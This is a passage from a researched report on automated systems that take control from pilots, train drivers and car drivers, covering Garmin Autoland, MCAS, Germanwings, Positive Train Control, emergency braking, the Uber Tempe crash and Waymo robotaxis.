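The pressure check is faster because people without oxygen can lose consciousness within minutes. If the aircraft is above 20,000 feet and the cabin air becomes as thin as it is at 12,500 feet, the autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees left, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet. If the crew does nothing within a minute after the aircraft levels off, Autoland begins.

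The attitude check is meant for a pilot who is slumped over the controls or disoriented. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and then checks whether the pilot responds. It lands the aircraft only if the pilot does not respond.

These checks rely only on limits and timers, with no camera, heart monitor or model of the pilot's state of mind. In each case, a pilot who is conscious and paying attention can prevent the landing with a simple action, which should keep false takeovers rare. However, Autoland cannot recognise a conscious pilot who is behaving dangerously, since he can take the same action.

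Once active, Autoland sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday call. It waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, then announces the airport and runway it has chosen. It chooses them based on the weather, the wind, the runway length and whether the airport has a control tower. On the way it avoids terrain, known obstacles and serious weather, and shows the passengers what is happening. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes along the centre line and shuts down the engines.

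It also behaves in ways that would be unacceptable from a human pilot. The FAA warns that it does not see and avoid other aircraft, does not check notices of closed runways and will not change its route when a controller asks. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. The Air Current adds that it can't abandon a bad approach and try again.

Regulators accepted these limits because they assumed nobody else could fly the aircraft. Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but this requires two or three copies of the important equipment and specially equipped airports. Regulators' safety target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that holding Autoland to that standard would have kept it out of most small aircraft. Garmin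 argued for lower standards because a flight that has lost its only pilot is likely to crash anyway, and the FAA and EASA largely agreed.

This reasoning depends on whether the pilot is able to fly. Garmin has not disclosed how reliable Autoland is, but even a version that crashed on one landing in a hundred would save 99 of every 100 aircraft whose only pilot had died. If the pilot were fit, using that version would be far more dangerous than letting the pilot land. Permission to take control was therefore limited by the pilot's condition as well as by the machine's actions. The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

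The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. In September 2026, the FAA and EASA both approved it for the PC-12 PRO, a larger single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had Autoland, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

### Colorado, December 2025

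According to Garmin, Autoland first handled a real emergency all the way to the ground on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The emergency descent began automatically, and Autoland then landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver at about 2:20 in the afternoon.

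During the flight, an automated voice wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* includes a statement from Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. He said the pilots had put on their oxygen masks immediately, and that reports of their incapacitation came only from the system's automatic messages. According to Townsley, they decided to leave Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. He said they monitored it and were ready to fly the aircraft themselves if it malfunctioned.

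This account comes from the operator, which had an interest in defending its crew. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight. But the account fits the rest of the record. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* cites a local report that neither man needed medical treatment, and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next morning. The operator did not say in its statement whether the pilots let the one-minute timer run out on purpose or were too busy to respond. The FAA opened an investigation into the activation.

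The Colorado case was only partly a false takeover, because the emergency was real. The descent was arguably a rescue, because the machine began it while the two pilots were dealing with their masks. The landing is harder to classify. The machine started it on a mistaken inference about the crew, but once the pilots noticed and chose not to cancel, they were delegating the landing to it. That made it more like Google's operators leaving the cooling to software than like a machine saving an unconscious pilot.

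The pilots could switch Autoland off, but their options were limited while it was on. Another pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that changing frequency would require cancelling Autoland. Garmin had designed the screens and controls for frightened passengers, so a trained crew had no way to let the system fly while they handled the radio. Straub said the company was learning from the event.

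In October 2026, Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one real activation. The regulator approved Autoland within eight months of the forecast, but the first recorded use came a year after the forecast's deadline, even on the latest reading of that deadline. The pilots in that case were fit to fly, so Autoland has not yet rescued anyone in the situation for which regulators approved it.

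### Overruling a pilot who is awake

Auto GCAS and Autoland act when the pilot appears not to be flying the aircraft effectively, but flight-envelope protection also limits pilots who are awake and steering. Airbus introduced it on the A320, which entered airline service in 1988. The pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, raising its nose beyond 30 degrees, lowering it beyond 15 or exceeding 2.5 g, however hard the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past them.

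For light aircraft, Garmin sells a milder form that nudges the controls back towards safe flight. If the nudging is prolonged, the autopilot engages and levels the aircraft.

Airbus's protection overrides the pilot, but it isn't a takeover, because the pilot still chooses where to go within the limits. The system doesn't need to assess the pilot, because airline pilots almost never have a good reason to exceed those limits. But it depends on its sensors. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down as if to prevent a stall, injuring more than 100 people. When the nose first dropped, the captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft didn't respond immediately.

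If Airbus's computers detect that sensor readings conflict, they can drop many of the protections and leave the pilots to fly, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009. That is safer than acting on bad data, but it returns control to the crew just when flying has become harder.

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had no such safeguard. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at high angles of attack. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When the angle of attack appeared too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

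On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it until he passed the controls to his first officer. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at that speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

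Both crews had an off switch for MCAS. The crew who flew the Lion Air jet the day before its crash had the same fault, used the switch and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so both Lion Air crews had to work out what was wrong while the system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Even a takeover that is easy to cancel in principle can be very hard to cancel when alarms are sounding, the cause is unknown and the function keeps restarting.

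A mistaken action by Auto GCAS also does less harm than one by MCAS. If Auto GCAS activates by mistake, the jet climbs, and the pilot loses some seconds and perhaps a target. A mistake by MCAS pushed the aircraft towards the ground, regardless of how close the ground was. People deciding whether to permit a takeover should therefore consider where the aircraft ends up if the machine is wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

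In November 2020 the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again, with MCAS still installed but much weaker. The revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly. The FAA still allowed it to act against a conscious pilot, but only within limits that let the pilots always overpower it with the control column.

### What would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot?

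The Germanwings aircraft that crashed on 24 March 2015 was an A320 with Airbus's protections working. *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), gives the official sequence. The aircraft levelled off at 38,000 feet at 09:27:20. The captain left the cockpit at 09:30:24, and twenty-nine seconds later the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, commanded the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain couldn't get back in. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 09:41:06, ten minutes and thirteen seconds after the command, killing all 150 people aboard.

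The protections did not stop the descent because it was smooth and stayed within the limits. The autopilot was following a valid command. A terrain warning sounded in the cockpit for about the last 25 seconds, but the aircraft, like Uber's test car, had no authority to act on the danger its equipment detected.

Detecting the danger in this crash could have been very simple. The co-pilot selected an altitude thousands of feet below the level of the ground ahead, and he wasn't approaching a runway. A computer could compare the selected altitude with a terrain map and reject any target below the ground, without assessing the pilot's intentions. The same rule would have covered the 2013 crash of a Mozambican airliner in Namibia, which killed 33 people after a captain alone in the cockpit selected altitudes below ground level.

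Such a rule would probably have been triggered before the crash, on the outbound flight to Barcelona. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Germanwings crash copilot tried descent on earlier flight, report says* (2015), Lubitz set the altitude to 100 feet five times in about four minutes while he was alone in the cockpit. AIN (2015), an aviation news service, reports that the aircraft was already descending when he did this. He restored the correct setting before the captain returned, and the flight landed normally. A refusal on that flight would have looked like a false alarm or an input error unless somebody had reviewed the data before the next departure.

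But refusing an altitude setting would have removed only the easiest method. Lubitz could have disconnected the autopilot and pushed the stick forward. For as long as he stayed in the cockpit, the aircraft would have had to ignore his stick, keep flying at a safe height, and prevent him from disabling the computers or shutting down the engines.

Such a lockout would need exceptions. A crew that has lost both engines has to land wherever it can, as a US Airways crew did on the Hudson River in 2009. A crew with a fire aboard may reasonably choose to land in a field now rather than on a runway in 20 minutes. Each exception is also a way round the lockout, because a pilot who knows that engine failure restores his authority can shut down the engines. Telling a real emergency from a staged one requires judging the pilot's intent, which is much harder than checking an altitude against a map.

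The flying itself would have been easy by comparison. The Germanwings aircraft descended at a shallow angle for ten minutes, so the autopilot could have levelled off gently at almost any time before the last part of the descent. A steep dive would be harder to recover from because airliner structures are certified for 2.5 g, not the 5 g that Auto GCAS uses. In the 45-degree dive described earlier, an airliner would need about 1,250 metres for the pull-up alone.

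No system now in service on airliners appears able to detect a deliberate descent like Lubitz's and then hold control against the pilot. Warning equipment doesn't take control, and envelope protection would again have permitted the descent. Autoland might not have stopped it even if it had been fitted, because the cabin pressure was normal, the flight was smooth, and the descent lasted only about half as long as the system's 20-minute inactivity timer. Lubitz could also have cancelled it. Auto GCAS would have come closest, because it would have pulled up before the mountain whatever the pilot intended, but it is fitted to fighters, and he could have overridden it.

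The authorities responded to the Germanwings crash with measures aimed at people rather than automation. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* classifies the crash as deliberate flight into terrain and describes the co-pilot's history of depression. The bureau's recommendations covered pilots' mental health, their medical supervision and the limits of medical confidentiality. In the days after the crash, EASA recommended that two people should always be in the cockpit. A second person can notice a dangerous command and call for help, without anyone having to give a computer the power to lock out both pilots.

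### The five tests applied

The table gives the most demanding reading of each test that each system passes.

| System | AI-based | Takeover | Self-authorisation | Advance authority | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Lenient: written rules | Lenient: pilot can cancel | Lenient | Strict | Strict: rescues on record since 2014 |
| Garmin Autoland | Lenient: written rules | Lenient: pilot can cancel | Lenient | Strict | Lenient from 2020; strict from December 2025, if Colorado counts |
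| Airbus envelope protection | Lenient: written rules | Fails: overrides only | Lenient | Strict | Lenient: routine since 1988, but no takeovers |
| MCAS, 2018–19 | Lenient: written rules | Disputed | Lenient | Lenient | Strict, if its actions were takeovers |

Judging by their public descriptions, all four systems are rule-based. The Air Current calls Autoland deterministic, meaning the same inputs produce the same behaviour. Learned systems have flown F-16s in trials, and Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project to use AI to steer fighters away from missiles, much as Auto GCAS steers them away from the ground. That project is also test work, and civil regulators would need a way to certify a learned trigger before they could approve one.

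Whether Autoland authorises itself to take control is debatable. Although judging that a pilot is incapacitated seems to require interpretation, and Colorado showed that the system can get it wrong, the system only compares readings with limits and counts down a timer. Engineers did the interpreting when they decided that a minute's silence after an emergency descent should mean incapacity.

MCAS comes closest to a takeover in the strict sense. On two flights, pilots resisted it and failed to stop it in time. But another crew had switched it off the day before the first crash, which is the best evidence that pilots could cancel it, so a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether it counts. The advance authorisation for MCAS was also weaker than the aircraft's approval suggests. In its original safety assessment, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees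 at a time, but the version that entered service could move it by 2.5 degrees.

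## Have machines taken control from drivers on roads and railways?

A computer can safely override a train driver much more easily than an airline pilot, because it only has to stop the train. Since the end of 2020, computers have been able to stop a train against its driver's wishes on all the American main lines where the law requires it. On roads, most new cars can brake for a driver who has missed an obstacle, and some can stop when the driver no longer responds. Robotaxis do far more of the driving than any of these systems, but they don't take control from a person, since nobody aboard is in control to begin with.

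### Stopping a train against its driver's wishes

Positive Train Control (PTC) is a family of American systems that brake a train when its driver fails to. According to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020), PTC is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excess speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

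A train may travel only as far as its current "movement authority" allows, for example to the next red signal. In one version of PTC, described by the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the US rail safety regulator, signalling equipment beside the track sends this limit to a computer on the locomotive. The computer predicts how far the train would travel before it could stop. Roughly, that distance is

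d = v t + v² / (2(b − g s)) + m,

where v is the train's speed, t the time the brakes take to grip, b the deceleration they produce on level track, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the downhill slope and m a safety margin. Calculating d for every speed gives the braking curve.

Suppose a freight train is moving at 50 mph (22.4 metres a second), and its brakes take 10 seconds to grip and then slow it by 0.2 metres per second every second. Including a 150-metre safety margin, it needs about 1.6 kilometres to stop on level track and about 2.8 kilometres on a 1% downhill slope. As the train nears the point where it must brake, the computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't slow down, the computer applies the brakes, which the Federal Railroad Administration describes as a last recourse. On the system most freight railroads use, the driver typically can't release the brakes until the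 train has stopped.

Predicting the stopping distance is the hard part, because the computer has no exact figures for the train's weight or how well each wagon's brakes work. The train runs past the limit if the computer underestimates the distance, and an overestimate can stop a train whose driver was about to brake in good time. *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* explains that designers traditionally added a large margin so that no train would overshoot. The Federal Railroad Administration (2013) found that the resulting algorithms were too conservative and could interfere with normal running, and it funded research into better ones. One approach was to measure how a particular train behaves and adjust its braking curve accordingly.

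Congress required PTC after a crash in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, on 12 September 2008. A commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Three years earlier, in Graniteville, South Carolina, a switch left in the wrong position sent a freight train into a parked one, and nine people died after a tank wagon leaked chlorine. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, passed in October 2008, set a deadline of the end of 2015. According to the Department of Transportation, Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions.

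The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. Installation had taken twelve years, even though Congress had permitted the system from the start. It was slow partly because American railroads run many of their trains on one another's tracks, so their equipment has to work together. GAO's *Positive Train Control*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that some railroads still had much work to do on this in 2020.

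People probably died because of the delay. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has said that PTC could have prevented numerous fatal crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020). In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. PTC was not yet working on that stretch. The crash is very close to Lawless's 2019 example of a machine rescuing people from a distracted train engineer. By then, PTC was already running on most of the track that needed it.

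### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or both to detect an obstacle ahead. It typically warns the driver first, and brakes if the driver neither brakes nor steers away. Engineers have to choose how late the system can wait before braking. To avoid a stationary car by braking alone, a car approaching at speed v with a braking deceleration a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit. With dry-road braking of 9 metres per second squared, this is half a second at 20 mph and about one and a half seconds at 62 mph.

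Steering round an obstacle takes about the same time at any speed. A car that has to move two metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.9 seconds. Below roughly 36 mph, the computer can therefore wait to brake until the driver can no longer swerve in time, so it is unlikely to interrupt a driver who is planning to steer away. At higher speeds, it has to brake while an attentive driver might still be about to change lanes. This helps to explain the limits of the system that Volvo fitted to the 2017 XC90, which could prevent a collision with another vehicle up to a speed difference of 31 mph and could only make the impact less severe above that, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

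In most cars, the driver can cancel automatic emergency braking by steering or by pressing the accelerator hard. UN Regulation 152, the international standard for these systems in cars and vans, requires a way to interrupt the braking. Many cars also let the driver switch the system off in a menu. But an emergency stop lasts only a second or two, and a driver surprised by the brakes may not react before it is over.

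Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found that cars with both a warning and automatic braking had about half as many police-reported crashes into the vehicle ahead as cars without them. A later IIHS study found 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes with pedestrian-detecting AEB, but no benefit in the dark on unlit roads. Where AEB was an optional extra, its buyers may have been more careful drivers, although the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex.

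The evidence on unnecessary braking consists mostly of complaints. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reports in *NHTSA* that some drivers blamed shadows under a bridge or guardrails on a bend. In May 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in late 2026. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* reports that false braking on a snowy Michigan road made one driver's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. These reports show that braking systems sometimes take control when they shouldn't and that this can be dangerous, but they can't show how common it is without the number of miles driven.

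Carmakers that sell in the United States accepted automatic emergency braking (AEB) before any law there required it. In 2016, twenty of them promised to fit it to nearly all the new cars they sold there by 2022, and by the end of 2023 all twenty had it on at least 95 percent, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The dispute is now about how capable it must be. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* adds that they must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and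 prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

Carmakers sued in January 2025. Their trade group says the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake unpredictably. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models in which the systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. The carmakers have an interest in a weaker rule, but the arithmetic of steering and braking supports part of their complaint, because a car that is to stop from 62 mph must start braking while the driver could still steer out of the way.

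The European Union has moved faster than the United States. It has required automatic emergency braking (AEB) that reacts to other vehicles on all new cars since July 2024, and AEB that also reacts to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. It has required a form of AEB on heavy trucks since 2015, while the United States proposed a rule for trucks in 2023 but has not adopted it.

### When the driver stops responding

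Railways have long used a "dead man's" handle, which stops the train if the driver lets go. Cars need a more elaborate system, because drivers on a quiet motorway may hardly move the wheel and a sudden stop in a fast lane is dangerous. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, which went on sale several years before the 2019 bet, monitors the driver's use of the steering, accelerator and brake. If it detects none, it sounds a warning, jolts the brakes to rouse the driver, and then keeps the car in its lane with the hazard lights on while it slows to a stop. Newer systems also use a camera to check whether the driver's eyes are open, and some can move the car towards the edge of the road.

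Two UN regulations set the conditions under which cars may take control from drivers. Regulation 79, on steering, permits a "risk mitigation function" that steers for a limited time to bring the car to a safe stop once the driver is confirmed to be unresponsive. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves along a motorway lane while the person behind the wheel does something else. The car must check that the driver is still available, from signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. When it nears the limits of what it can handle, it must signal the driver to take over.

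If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car can begin to stop, normally slowing by no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car at 130 km/h would travel about 360 metres in those ten seconds and at least another 160 metres while braking. The driver can take back control at any point.

European authorities approve such functions before a model goes on sale. The United States does not apply these UN rules, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the same function can reach American drivers without any official reviewing it.

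In July 2021, Norwegian police reported that a Tesla had slowed to a stop in a tunnel with a drunk and apparently unconscious man at the wheel. The driver-assistance software was already steering when he passed out, but he was supposed to be supervising it, so the stop counts as a takeover. He fits Lawless's phrase "misbehaving human operator" better than a fainting fighter pilot does. Whether the car averted an accident is less clear, since a stationary car in a tunnel is itself a hazard.

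### What Uber's software detected in Tempe

An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's final report, published in November 2019, gives a more complicated account of the crash than early reports, which suggested that the car's software had determined that it needed to brake but was not allowed to. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact.

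The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its staff had occasionally encountered people doing this.

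At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds it calculated that this was no longer possible and classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Nothing alerted the operator when this second began. After it ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its permitted braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

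Uber had added the delay because of false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a delay might be reasonable in an experimental system. Another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions, but traffic behind the cars was evidently a danger.

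Removing the one-second pause alone would not have prevented the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had gripped at once. But Uber's software could brake at only 0.71 g and had to build up to that gradually. A rough calculation suggests that, within those limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more. To avoid hitting her, the software needed to recognise the danger sooner or be allowed to brake harder.

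The Volvo had left the factory with a simpler system, automatic emergency braking (AEB), that might have done both. Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no means of prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, its AEB would have avoided her, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get past, and in the other three it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British insurers' test centre, re-created the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

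Uber had left emergency braking to a person who was watching a video on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Withholding authority from a machine because a person has better judgment only helps if that person is watching the road.

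When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and changed its own radars' frequency to prevent interference. It also gradually removed the one-second pause and let its software brake hard even when that would only soften a collision. Leaving Volvo's system on is probably the most useful of these changes for other machines, because a simple system with one narrow power can act as a check on a more capable but less predictable one, so nobody has to trust the capable system in every emergency.

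### Robotaxis have nobody to take over from

A robotaxi passenger can ask the car to pull over but can't drive it. The company puts the software in charge before the ride begins, so this is a handover, like Google's transfer of data-centre cooling to its software. It also grants much more authority than Sofge, Lawless and Mittu had in mind, because it covers whole journeys among people who never agreed to take part.

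Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest American robotaxi service. It opened to the public in three more cities in September 2026, for a total of 14, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the total at 15 after the Las Vegas launch, with more than 4,000 cars. Waymo provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In California, it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to official figures reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove there.

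Waymo's own safety comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The reduction was 95 percent for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

The human rate is an estimate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 percent lower.

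An independent study by the IIHS reached a similar conclusion. It compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, but its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher. David Harkey, the IIHS president, said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

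Waymo's breakdown by type of crash suggests that its cars' safety advantage over human drivers is not mainly due to automatic emergency braking (AEB). Some critics argue that it is, because the comparison sets Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars against all human traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. In the data up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 340. For rear-end crashes, which AEB is best at preventing, the figures were 73 and 139. The rear-end figure includes crashes in which somebody else ran into the robotaxi, which its own brakes could not have prevented, but the reduction at intersections is too large for ordinary AEB to explain.

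Waymo's record is still too short to judge whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so a few fatal crashes could change the comparison.

Waymo's rivals are harder to assess. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, so that early service would count as a supervised trial under the strict reading of the fifth test. Specialists at Johns Hopkins University, cited by Infobae, say companies' figures are difficult to compare because they lack uniform standards.

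Authorities can withdraw permission quickly, as California did with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said one reason was that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

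### What remote staff decide

Robotaxi companies employ remote workers who can see through the cars' cameras. Waymo says these workers do not steer or brake. In unclear situations, such as a blocked lane or a closed road, the software sends a question, and a worker can answer it or suggest a route. The software can reject this advice. The car has to handle anything urgent by itself, because a remote worker would respond too late. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

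The line between advising a self-driving car and making its decisions can be unclear. If a car stops because its software cannot determine whether a road is closed, and drives on only because a worker says it is open, a human is briefly in the loop, because the worker has made the decision that mattered.

Relying on remote staff caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and stationary robotaxis blocked junctions. Waymo then updated the software so that cars could proceed more decisively during a power cut. Google's data-centre operators had likewise stopped approving each action after finding it too much work, although a wrong decision at a dark junction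 can do far more harm than a wrong fan setting.

### Applying the five tests

As in the table for aircraft, each entry is the most demanding reading that the system passes.

| System | AI-based | Takeover | Self-authorisation | Advance authority | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Train Control | Lenient: written rules | Strict: driver typically can't release the brakes | Lenient | Strict: required by law | Strict |
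| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Strict, where a trained camera system recognises the pedestrian | Lenient: brief, and driver can usually cancel | Strict | Strict in the EU; lenient in the US until the new standard applies | Strict |
| Stopping for an unresponsive driver | Strict, if a trained camera system judges the driver's state | Lenient: driver can cancel | Strict with such a camera; otherwise lenient | Strict under UN rules; lenient in the US | Strict, if the Norwegian case counts |
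| Uber's test car, 2018 | Strict | Fails: software already driving | Fails | Fails for hard emergency braking | Fails: a trial |
| Waymo robotaxis | Strict | Fails: no operator aboard | Fails: the company puts the software in charge | Strict, where a state permit is required | Lenient: company staff stand by |

Positive train control (PTC) fits the strict definition of takeover more clearly than any aircraft system does. A train driver controls only speed, so a computer that holds the brakes on has full control, and a driver who wants to run a red signal cannot simply keep going. Regulators could accept this because a stopped train is usually safe.

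Pedestrian AEB has the opposite weakness. It relies on trained software to interpret a scene, but it takes control only briefly and leaves the steering to the driver. It was also on sale before autumn 2019, as the 2017 Volvo shows. No system in the table both uses learned judgement to decide when to step in and can keep control when the driver resists.

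## Do armed forces let machines decide to act?

Armed forces do let machines decide to act, but mainly in defence and after a commander has authorised them to. Since the 1980s, some warships have carried guns and missiles that can fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. US policy also allows weapons that go further than this, but they normally need approval from senior officials. AI-flown fighters are still in trials with a pilot aboard, and in the best-documented drone attacks in Ukraine, a person picks the target.

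### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that entered US Navy service in 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode it searches the sky, picks out fast objects heading for the ship, aims, fires up to 75 rounds a second and checks whether the target is still flying. It compares each radar contact with preset limits, such as a minimum and maximum speed.

The Navy accepts this because it has so little time to stop a missile. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres from a ship whose radar is 20 metres above the water, and arrives some 90 seconds later. Phalanx is effective only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. Confirming the target and pressing a button would take a sailor most of that time.

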